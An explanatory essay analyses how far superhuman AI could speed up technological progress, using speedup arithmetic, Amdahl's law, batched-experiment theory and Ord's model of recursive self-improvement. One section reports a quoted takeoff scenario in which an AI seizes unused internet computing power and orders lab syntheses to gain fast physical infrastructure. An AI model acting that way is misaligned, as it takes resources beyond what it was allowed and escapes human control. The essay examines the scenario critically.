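# Whether intelligence could compress decades of technological progress into years but not into minutes

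## The claim and the speeds it compares

Technological progress takes both thought and physical work. People have to form ideas, do calculations and write designs, and also run experiments, build equipment, grow cells and move materials. Artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeded human ability could do the thinking much faster. But the physical work has its own timescales, and a common argument holds that these limit how much such AI could speed up progress as a whole.

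A short version of the argument appeared in June 2025 on the Straight Dope, a general-interest message board, in a thread titled *If there is an intelligence explosion in the next few decades*. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. The poster rated a Nobel Prize winner's intellect at 10, imagined machines that reach 30 and then 5,000 on the same scale, and asked which real-world bottlenecks would remain. As an illustration, the poster guessed that the 2070s might bring a century's worth of progress in ten years but not in five minutes.

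The poster's reasons were that capital, land, electricity and the chemical elements would still be finite, the laws of physics would still hold, and the public might be slow to adopt new things. The poster also thought medical advances would probably still need real-world testing, unless digital models became reliable enough to replace it. Later in the thread, the poster added that an AI might come up with a malaria vaccine overnight, but someone would still have to test it on living people.

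Only some of these reasons concern time. A shortage of land or electricity limits how much anyone can build, but it does not by itself set a minimum time. A vaccine trial does, because immunity and side effects develop at the body's pace. Another participant said more generally that many things would still require experiments, which take time even if a superintelligent AI designs and runs them. A third objected to the premise, saying that intelligence is a collection of abilities and not one quantity. That is a fair criticism of the jump from 10 to 5,000, but it does not weaken the argument for a limit on speed, because if physical processes would hold back a machine of any intelligence, they would also hold back a less capable one.

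### From ten times faster to ten million times faster

The two halves of the claim are easier to compare as speedup factors, meaning the time some progress would have taken at the ordinary pace divided by the time it takes when accelerated. A century of progress in ten years is a speedup factor of 10. A century contains about 52.6 million minutes, so a century of progress in five minutes is a factor of about 10.5 million.

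| A century's worth of progress in | Speedup factor |
|---|---|
| ten years | 10 |
| one year | 100 |
| one month | 1,200 |
| one week | about 5,200 |
| one day | about 36,500 |
| one hour | about 877,000 |
| five minutes | about 10.5 million |

The poster's two figures differ by a factor of about a million, and most of the dispute is about the speeds in between. Someone who accepts ten years and rejects five minutes could still hold any view about a year, a month or a week. The difference matters in practice because it affects how much time people have to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to leave no time, by default, for extended deliberation or slow trial and error over the problems it brings.

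The poster probably meant "five minutes" as "almost at once", but it is close to a figure that others have derived from hardware. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), an essay on smarter-than-human intelligence, compares human neurons, most of which can fire at most 200 times a second, with computer chips that run at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. The essay then uses a more cautious figure, a millionfold speedup in thinking, at which a year of thought would take 31 seconds. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers gives a speedup of six to eight orders of magnitude for human-level AI running at electronic speeds.

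These numbers are rough, because a chip may need many cycles for one step of reasoning and the brain does far more in parallel, as Kuipers points out. If progress consisted only of thought, a millionfold speedup would compress a century of it into about 53 minutes, and a ten-millionfold speedup would compress it into just over five. Anyone who denies that a century of progress could fit into five minutes must therefore either doubt that machines will think that fast or believe that progress involves something besides thinking. The poster's reasons all support the second position.

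### The intelligence explosion and the near-instant scenario

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

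Good's reasoning is about how intelligent the machines become. It does not specify the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, for instance from one AI system to its successor. It also does not show that medicines or power stations would improve as quickly as the machines. Later writers gave very different durations. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (2005) distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, from a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours. Vinge thought there were reasons to find the hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about.

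The best-known account of what an AI might do in so short a time is a passage that Kevin Kelly (2008) quoted in *Thinkism* in order to attack it. In the passage, a smarter-than-human AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that synthesise peptides (short protein chains), and two days later a courier delivers the products. When mixed together, they assemble themselves into a tiny sound-controlled device that can build more advanced nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules).

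In a link, Kelly credits the passage to *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, an essay from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2006) told a similar story in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which everything takes about a week once the AI can solve protein folding. He presented the story as imagined and added that a far faster mind might find a better route. The idea is still in use. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book has a page, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the technologies that a smarter-than-human AI might invent.

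Even here, two days go by while a parcel travels. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that is almost 5,500 years of thought, and doubling the speed of the mind again would not bring the parcel any sooner. The scenario is a convenient place to fix some terms:

- Cognitive work is the part of research and engineering that consists of thinking, calculating and writing. Solving protein folding on a computer is cognitive work.
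- Latency is the time between starting a physical process and having its result. Here it is two days for the proteins.
- The minimum time is the shortest time a process can take, however well anyone plans it. Two days is not the minimum for a delivery, since a faster courier would cut it, but the chemistry of building a protein has a minimum that no courier can change.
- A serial chain is a sequence of steps each of which needs the result of the one before, so that they cannot run at once. The AI cannot mix proteins that it has not yet received.
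- A round is one batch of experiments run at the same time, whose results decide the next batch. Orders to a dozen laboratories at once make up a single round.

The scenario's weak point is its assumption that the proteins and the device both work on the first attempt. If the AI needed a hundred attempts, each depending on the last, the deliveries alone would take 200 days. The scenario's speed therefore depends more on this assumption than on fast thinking.

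Yudkowsky's answer to the waiting is that the AI has to do it only once. The AI uses the proteins to get what he calls rapid infrastructure, meaning tools that can manipulate the world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular machines would qualify because their basic operations are so fast. Once the AI has them, he argues, events proceed at its own pace. If he is right, how strong the case for the five-minute limit is depends on when the clock starts. The courier delivery alone rules out five minutes if the clock starts when the AI appears, but if it starts when the molecular machines are ready, the limit has to come from the minimum times of the machines and of whatever they build.

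One step of the scenario, predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, has since become practical. Biologists had long wanted to do this because a protein's shape determines much of what it does. In November 2020 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold could do it, and Fortune (2020) reported a bioengineer's hope that designed proteins might one day serve as self-assembling machines. No such machines followed within days, but this does not refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and not the general intelligence of the scenario. Predicting the shape of a given protein is also easier than finding a protein that will do a given job. According to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, AlphaFold did not replace biological experiments but made the need for them clearer.

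### Kelly's reply

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, imagined that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "Not much." He thought the near-instant scenario confused intelligence with work, and coined "thinkism" for the belief that clever enough thinking will solve problems. He wrote, "Thinking is only part of science; maybe even a small part."

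Kelly argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because it does not contain the necessary data. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argued that most experiments on living things take years, months or at least days, and that a cell's metabolism does not speed up when the experimenter thinks faster. Kelly allowed that simulations could run much faster than the things they represent, but researchers would have to check them against the real thing in calendar time.

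Kelly gave examples but did not estimate the speedup factor. He expected AI to accelerate discovery, he hoped significantly, but he objected to the idea of instant results. *Thinkism* does not rule out a century of progress in ten years. It strongly supports the poster's five-minute limit but provides little basis for judging whether a century of progress could happen in one year.

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct response, addresses both parts. On information, it argues that more intelligent minds need less data to reach a conclusion, so they might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would learn from a thousand. Its historical evidence is a set of inventions that came long after their ingredients were available, such as the hot-air balloon. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for one, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. Such cases show that thought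 is sometimes the missing ingredient, but not how often, because the author picked cases where nothing else seemed to be missing. On time, *Think Twice* proposes that an AI could run experiments faster and more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose better ones.

*Think Twice* also guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster during the six years of the Second World War than before, counting radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers as products of those years. The guess is generous, because engineers had working radar and jet engines before the war began. Even a fourfold speedup is well short of tenfold, and much further from the thousands needed to fit a century into a week. The wartime example does show that money, people and urgency can speed up progress while the physics of experiments stays the same.

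### What a century's worth of progress means

These speedup factors have no definite value until someone defines progress and says how to measure it. The two common ways of doing so can give different answers about the same decade.

One way to measure progress is by growth in productivity, the amount people can produce with a given amount of work and other resources. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, it multiplies by about 7.2 in a century. To get the same increase in ten years, it would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year. If the ordinary growth rate is 1 per cent, productivity multiplies by about 2.7 in a century, and matching that in ten years would take growth of about 10.5 per cent a year. On this measure the mix of inventions does not matter. Very fast progress in software could make up for slow progress in medicine if software is a large enough part of the economy.

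The other way is to list specific achievements. A list for the twentieth century might include antibiotics, nuclear power, the computer and the Moon landing, and one for a future century might include working fusion power and a treatment that slows ageing. A list is complete only when its slowest item is complete. If researchers need thirty years of follow-up to prove that a treatment lengthens life, progress elsewhere cannot bring that item within a decade. Limits from physical processes therefore constrain a list much more than an average. The timing also depends on whether an item counts when someone invents it or when people can use it, since building factories and gaining public acceptance take time.

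The claim must also specify the ordinary pace of progress. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that a century of progress "at today's rate" would take only 25 calendar years. He gets 25 if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. With smooth doubling, the answer is about 30. Either way, progress speeds up by a factor of three or four without a sudden jump in intelligence, because Kurzweil compared accelerating progress with a fixed present-day rate. A decade of progress in the 2070s would look less impressive against the pace of the 2060s than against the pace of 2025.

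### What the date changes

The poster gave the 2070s as an illustration and said in the same sentence that it was impossible to tell. Many forecasts put very capable AI earlier. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran four informal polls of AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, and the median answers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2029, and reaffirmed the date in 2024. Human-level AI is far below 5,000 on the poster's scale. It is closer to what Dario Amodei calls "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

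An earlier date changes the equipment the AI starts with, but not the minimum time a chemical reaction or a clinical trial takes. In the 2070s there might already be automated laboratories and large numbers of robots. An AI that arrived in the 2040s might have to wait for people and machines to build them, and the length of the wait would depend on their doubling time, which is how long their number takes to double.

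## How unavoidable waiting caps the speedup

Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they were deciding whether to build machines with many processors. Programmers can split some parts of a program among the processors, but other parts have to run one step at a time, and extra processors don't speed those up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl used this fact to defend machines with a single fast processor in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40 per cent of the instructions in real programs were inherently sequential. He thought programmers might halve that share but probably never cut it by two-thirds, and concluded that many processors could make a program at most five to seven times faster.

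Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, and it applies to research in the same way. Suppose a project takes a time T at the ordinary pace. A share w of that time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and the rest is cognitive work, which an AI does s times faster. The project then takes wT for the waiting plus (1 − w)T/s for the thinking. Dividing T by this total gives

speedup factor = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

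As s grows, the thinking takes less and less time, and the speedup factor approaches 1/w but never exceeds it. If 1 per cent of the time is unavoidable waiting, an AI that thinks ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of about 9, one that thinks 100 times faster by about 50, and one that thinks a million times faster by just under 100. Most of the gain therefore comes at speeds well below those of the near-instant scenario. Amodei assumes that powerful AI will work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In this example, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the speedup achieved by thinking 100 times faster.

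The limit is tighter when AI speeds up only a small part of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If engineers spend 20 per cent of a project writing the design and an AI writes it 20 times faster, the project goes only 1.235 times faster. Even if the AI wrote the design instantly, the project would go only 1.25 times faster. These figures are illustrative, and they would change if AI also sped up the checking and debugging.

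For a century of progress, w is the unavoidable waiting divided by 100 years. The table also shows how many day-long tests, each depending on the one before, would add up to that much waiting.

| Unavoidable waiting | Share of the century (w) | Highest speedup factor | Day-long tests in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten years | 10% | 10 | about 3,650 |
| one year | 1% | 100 | about 365 |
| one month | 0.08% | 1,200 | about 30 |
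| one day | 0.003% | 36,525 | 1 |

A single indispensable step that takes more than five minutes is therefore enough to rule out a century of progress in five minutes. Ruling out a century of progress in six months is much harder, because it requires showing that the indispensable steps that must happen one after another add up to more than six months.

Most of the waiting in research today does not count towards w. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, and observes that AI currently improves almost none of them. These delays help explain why research is slow now, but no physical law requires them to be this long. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) also applies Amdahl's law to science, and lists ten-billion-dollar telescopes, factories needed to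 test an idea at scale, and safety certificates for aircraft among the bottlenecks. Each of these probably has a minimum duration much shorter than the time it takes today.

The share also differs between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will accelerate formal and theoretical subjects first, because the other sciences have to wait for physical validation. In pure mathematics w is close to zero, since checking a proof needs no laboratory.

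### The longest chain

Amdahl's formula treats research as a single sequence of steps, but thousands of laboratories work at once and their waiting overlaps. If a thousand laboratories each wait a week for a result in the same week, only one week goes by. Adding up all the waiting in a century of research would therefore greatly overestimate w.

A project takes at least as long as its longest serial chain, the sequence of dependent steps whose latencies add up to the most time. Suppose a two-week test and a five-week test can start together, and a three-week final test needs both results. The project then takes at least eight weeks. Making the two-week test instant or hiring more people would not shorten that minimum.

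*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of AI agents and connects it to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late project also adds communication. However, the serial step in its model is human judgement, which a more capable AI might take over, while it could not take over the growth of a cell culture. Some calculations are also serial. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours' current states. A faster processor helps with such problems, but adding more processors does not.

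A project might be a chain of ten rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and one week of testing, for a total of 30 weeks. Waiting for tests makes up a third of that time, so even an AI that thought instantly would need ten weeks, a speedup factor of 3. If the AI also chose its tests so well that it needed only three rounds, the project would take three weeks, a factor of 10. If it then found a way to run each test in a day, the project would take three days, a factor of 70.

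That factor of 70 is the product of 3 from faster thinking, about 3.3 from fewer rounds, and 7 from shorter tests. If the AI thought at 100 times human speed instead of instantly, the three-day project would take about three and a half days. To finish in five minutes, though, it would have to run each of the three tests in 100 seconds.

### Replacing rounds with extra tests

The number of rounds an AI could save depends on the problem, and computer scientists have calculated it exactly for some simple problems. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of a million increasing doses at which a drug has an effect. If they test one dose at a time, they can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each result. They need 20 tests in 20 rounds, because 20 halvings reduce a million possibilities to one.

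If they have time for only three rounds, they can test 99 evenly spaced doses at once, which narrows the range to 10,000 doses. Another 99 tests narrow it to 100, and a final 99 find the threshold, for a total of 297 tests. With only one round, they have to test practically every dose. In general, finding a threshold among N levels in k rounds takes about k times the k-th root of N tests. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) proved in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

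| Rounds | Tests needed for a million levels |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 54 |
| 3 | 297 |
| 2 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 |

Cutting the search from 20 rounds to 6 requires 34 extra tests, while cutting it from two rounds to one requires almost a million. Even unlimited laboratories can speed up this search by at most a factor of 20, because testing one dose at a time takes only 20 rounds.

Parallel testing saves far more time when the possibilities have no order. Suppose one of a million chemical compounds works, and testing one compound gives no clue about the others. Finding it takes about 500,000 tests on average if they are run one at a time, and a million if they are all run at once. Brânzei and colleagues showed that the number of rounds never changes the average number of tests in such a search by more than about a factor of two. If each test lasts a week, enough laboratories could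 cut the search from about 9,600 years to one week. Large numbers of laboratories or robots therefore save the most time where researchers know too little to search cleverly.

Real experiments are also noisy, so researchers have to repeat them, but a few rounds are usually enough to decide where more repetition is worthwhile. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied a clinical trial that compares two treatments and has to handle its patients in batches. Each batch is split evenly between the treatments until one is clearly ahead at the end of a batch, and every later patient receives that one. If neither is clearly ahead before the last batch, everyone in it receives whichever has done better so far.

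Perchet and colleagues measured this policy by its regret, the benefit lost compared with giving everyone the better treatment from the start. In the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the regret for a million patients is on the order of 10,000 with two batches, 2,700 with three and 1,600 with four. Reconsidering after every patient would reduce it to about 1,000, so four batches are nearly as good as a million. The policies also did well in simulations that used data from a real trial. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) later gave improved methods that reach the best possible regret with a number of batches that grows only logarithmically with the number of trials.

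Picking the best of many candidates takes similarly few rounds. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for finding the coins most likely to land heads when each coin's chance is unknown. The method tosses every coin a few times and discards most of them. It then uses the tosses this saves on the remaining coins, so it can discard an even larger fraction in the next round. Earlier methods that used the fewest possible tosses needed a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of coins, or about 20 for a million coins. The new method needs at most five for any realistic number of coins. A single round can also work, but it takes perhaps 20 times as many tosses for a million coins.

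These results support the suggestion in *Think Twice* that an AI could save time by running many experiments at once. They also show that this does not require superhuman intelligence. The three-round project in the example above is quite plausible if the problem is to find a threshold or pick the best candidate from a list.

### When extra tests do not help

In other problems, each answer determines what is worth asking next. In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, Balkanski and Singer (2018) studied the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface with very many dimensions, where each test reveals the height at one chosen point. They built surfaces from hidden blocks of information. The answers in the first round of parallel tests almost always depend only on the first block, so the searcher cannot learn about the second block until the second round, and so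 on.

On these surfaces, the error after r rounds shrinks only as one over the square root of r, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Running a huge number of tests per round is barely better than running one. Balkanski and Singer acknowledge that the mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994. They designed these surfaces as worst cases, and parallel tests do help when there are only a few dimensions. The proof shows that parallel testing barely helps with some problems, but it doesn't show how many real research problems are like that.

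All of this theory also assumes that researchers start with a list of possible tests, such as doses, treatments or coins, and only have to decide which to try and when. Research often has no such list, because the next experiment may need an instrument or an idea that came out of the last one. Before microscopes existed, no batch of experiments, however large, could have included looking at bacteria. Such experiments have to run in successive rounds, and a century of progress probably contains many of them. Nobody has measured the longest chain of such rounds, and much of the disagreement over whether that progress would take closer to a month or ten years comes from different guesses about the chain's length.

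### Amodei's constant delay

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes one of the most careful guesses. He lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
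- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of these limits.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for instance, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

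The slowness of cells and machines adds directly to the unavoidable waiting, w. Missing data and complexity add to it when someone has to build an instrument or run a test to learn what thinking alone can't reveal. Human constraints can cause longer delays than any of these, but those delays have no fixed minimum.

From this list Amodei arrives at what he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects powerful AI to make at least ten times as many major discoveries in biology per year, so that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine would take 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, that 1,000 years of progress could happen in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one.

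Making 1,000 years of progress in ten and making 100 years of progress in one are both speedups of 100 times, so under Amdahl's law with a fixed w, either both are possible or neither is. Amodei distinguishes the two cases by treating the waiting as a roughly constant delay. Experiments have a certain latency, and researchers have to repeat the cycle some irreducible number of times, but they can pursue a great many discoveries side by side.

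A five-year delay would be 5 per cent of a century, which caps the speedup factor at 20, but only 0.5 per cent of a millennium, which caps it at 200. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's law in 1988. People who get a larger computer tend to use it for larger problems rather than to finish the old ones sooner, so the serial part becomes a smaller share of the work.

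The argument depends on how far discoveries build on one another. Amodei believes that many of the important ones in biology, perhaps most, are independent. As evidence that a lack of ingenuity often delays discoveries, he points out that the same few researchers tend to make the major ones, and that biologists knew of CRISPR, a natural system in bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. These observations support the idea that clever people could have made some discoveries much sooner. They are weaker evidence about how many discoveries must be made in sequence, for which he relies mainly on his experience as a biologist.

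Independence is also easier to believe for the next few decades than for a thousand years. Biologists could not have determined the structure of DNA from X-ray images before physicists discovered X-rays. If each century of progress added only two years of waiting that could not overlap with the rest, a millennium would take at least 20 years. That is consistent with Amodei's forecast of a century in a decade, but not with his more speculative idea of a millennium in 5 to 10 years.

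Other writers have criticised the forecast from both sides. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of the essay but thinks that human failings and legal limits will slow progress more than Amodei expects. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical rather than computational, and that Amodei mostly passes over the new laboratory tools needed to address them. On the other side, a commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asks how anyone can be confident that these bottlenecks have no workaround, when an AI civilisation could put far more thought into each of them than humanity has put into any subject so far.

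### Whether AI could shrink the waiting itself

The commenter's question applies to every use of Amdahl's law, because people measure w on current methods and an AI might invent different ones. Amdahl's formula still holds, but parallel computers went far beyond his own estimate of a factor of seven, because programmers reorganised the work and took on larger problems. Mathematicians have likewise reduced the number of rounds that some problems seemed to need. Balkanski and Singer describe a family of optimisation problems for which the best known methods needed a number of rounds proportional to the size of the problem, until researchers found methods that need only about the logarithm of that size.

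*AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, assumes that AI could eventually speed up AI research by a factor of 2,000. Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such a large speedup would require AI to accelerate practically every detail of the work. The forecasters had argued that AI could more than double the pace of progress without carrying out experiments any faster, even though this takes half of researchers' time. They reasoned that if AI chose much better experiments, researchers would need fewer of them.

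Newman replied that good choices cannot make up for every bottleneck. In *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, he imagined an AI superhuman at 190 research activities but little or no better than people at ten others. If those ten made up 1 per cent of the workload, he argued, they would cap the speedup at 100. But an AI that does a task no better than a person may still do it 30 times faster, which would raise the cap to 3,000, so the limit is firm only when it comes from waiting that takes the same time whoever does the work.

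In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew part of his objection because the forecast defines its milestones so that AI speeds up every activity involved. The remaining dispute was over how much more an AI could learn from each experiment. One commenter guessed that better choices and flawless execution could make experiments more than 100 times as useful. But that guess extrapolates from an estimated tenfold gap between average and top researchers, and nobody has tested it at speeds close to those in the forecast.

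The objection that w can change weakens the claim that a century of progress must take several years much more than it weakens the claim that it must take longer than minutes. Suppose a century of progress contains ten years of unavoidable waiting by current methods. An AI that needed a third as many rounds and ran each test in a third of the time would cut this to about 13 months, raising the cap on the speedup from 10 to 90. To cut the waiting to five minutes, however, the AI would have to shorten it by a factor of about a million, which would require replacing practically all physical tests with reasoning or simulation.

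New methods also take time to develop. Amodei expects physical limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them. Suppose a new instrument takes a year to build and makes every later test ten times faster. If ten years of waiting remain, building the instrument reduces the total to two years, including the year spent building it. If only one year remains, building it would bring the total to 13 months, so the AI would finish sooner with the old instrument.

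## Why AI that improves AI does not reach unlimited speed

In an intelligence explosion, each better AI system could help build the next one sooner. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes an extreme version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985.

Solomonoff started from a version of Moore's law, in which computing speeds double at regular intervals. Suppose AI systems take over the work of doubling computing speed, and the first doubling takes them two years. They then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

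If this could happen, the five-minute limit would not hold, at least for computing speed. At one doubling every two years, a century of progress is 50 doublings. After the first 19 doublings in Solomonoff's series, all the remaining ones would take about four minutes in total.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects infinite speed. Sustaining Moore's law has required ever more labour and money, computing has physical limits, and there is a limit to how quickly engineers can bring out new generations of chips. But the model is useful for finding out which assumption produces the infinite speed and how fast progress could still be without it.

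### Growth with and without a vertical asymptote

Ord begins with an equation that economists often use for growth. Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability, and suppose that capability grows at a rate that depends only on its current level:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

If r is 1, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. A therefore passes every finite level before a fixed moment, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Solomonoff's series corresponds to r = 2, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With r = 1.1, each doubling takes only 7 per cent less time than the last, but the curve still has a vertical asymptote.

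Whether r exceeds 1 depends on two effects that slow research down. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly. If AI does all the research, and A measures how much AI labour a given amount of computing power can provide, then r = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β.

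Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that the equation suggests otherwise only because it uses powers of A. For a general growth rate f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A), and for some faster-than-exponential growth, such as f(A) = A log A, that integral is infinite. In this example, the exponent itself grows exponentially, but A is finite at every moment. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. Among continuous equations, such cases occupy only a narrow band between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote.

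### Why each loop has to take less time

Continuous equations also assume that every improvement starts to help at once. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can work on its successor. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. These steps are too short to matter for the howl, but a step in AI research can last months or years.

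Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation with one that counts trips around the loop:

A after the next loop = A now + f(A now)

This change removes the asymptote if every loop takes the same time. For example, f(A) = A² reaches infinity in finite time in the continuous equation. With equal loops, capability that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five loops. This is very fast, but capability stays finite for any choice of f, because only a finite number of loops fit into any period and each one adds a finite amount.

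To reach unlimited speed in a finite time, the system has to complete infinitely many loops, so the time per loop has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total stays finite. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit, reaching about 14 years after a million loops. If the nth loop instead takes 1/2^n years, all the loops together take one year.

Ord's theorem puts the two requirements together. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

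- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements add up to an infinite total.

If both conditions hold, the system completes infinitely many loops by a certain date, and together they raise capability past every level. If the first fails, the system completes only finitely many loops by any given date, and if the second fails, capability never passes some fixed level, however many loops the system completes.

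Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose each loop multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth loop takes 1/n years. Capability soon becomes too large to write down, but it never becomes infinite. Now suppose the nth loop adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years. The improvements keep shrinking, but the system completes infinitely many loops in about 101 years, and capability is infinite by then.

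Ord distinguishes generation time, the interval between new systems, from doubling time, the time it takes capability to double. If a lab releases a new system every month, and each release multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one month. Capability then grows faster than exponentially but does not become infinite in a finite time. Ord considers this the normal case when each loop of improvement takes time, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

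Even an infinite value of A need not mean unlimited intelligence, because some measures become infinite when a system becomes completely reliable. If an AI that fails at one task in a hundred stops failing altogether, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it completes rises only from 99 to 100 per cent.

### A minimum of one week

Suppose each loop takes at least a week and still doubles computing speed. The first seven doublings follow Solomonoff's series, and the last of them takes about 11 days. The eighth would take less than six days in his series, but here it takes seven. Acceleration therefore stops after 3.97 years, just before the series would have reached infinite speed at year 4. From then on, computing speed doubles 52 times a year.

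That rate is still 104 times the original pace of one doubling every two years, so a century's worth of doublings takes 50 weeks. The same calculation, again with one doubling per loop, gives the following speeds for other minimum loop times.

| Minimum generation time | Doublings a year in the end | Speedup factor | Time for 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| one year | 1 | 2 | 50 years |
| three months | 4 | 8 | 12.5 years |
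| one month | 12 | 24 | about 4 years |
| one week | 52 | 104 | 50 weeks |
| one day | 365 | about 730 | 50 days |
| six seconds | about 5.3 million | about 10.5 million | five minutes |

If each loop brought one doubling, a century of progress would need loops of six seconds to fit into five minutes, or about ten weeks to fit into ten years.

But the condition that each loop brings one doubling matters as much as the minimum generation time. The minimum means that nobody can benefit from a better AI system before the loop that produces it has finished. It doesn't limit how much better that system is. If weekly loops followed the rule f(A) = A², capability would rise more than three-million-fold in five weeks, and one sufficiently productive loop could bring a century's worth of AI progress in a week. Anyone arguing that AI progress must take years therefore also has to show that something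 limits the gain from each loop.

### From seconds to decades

AI researchers work on many loops at once, and Ord's examples vary widely in length. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. Designing a better process for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method chipmakers use to print the finest circuits, takes decades.

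The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of useful changes quickly, because the model itself stays the same. Fast loops can therefore speed up progress for a while, but continued progress depends on the slower ones.

Pretraining is probably the most important slow step in software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that training runs can take three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress. They write that a lab can get around the delay by improving the same model with further training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability in less time.

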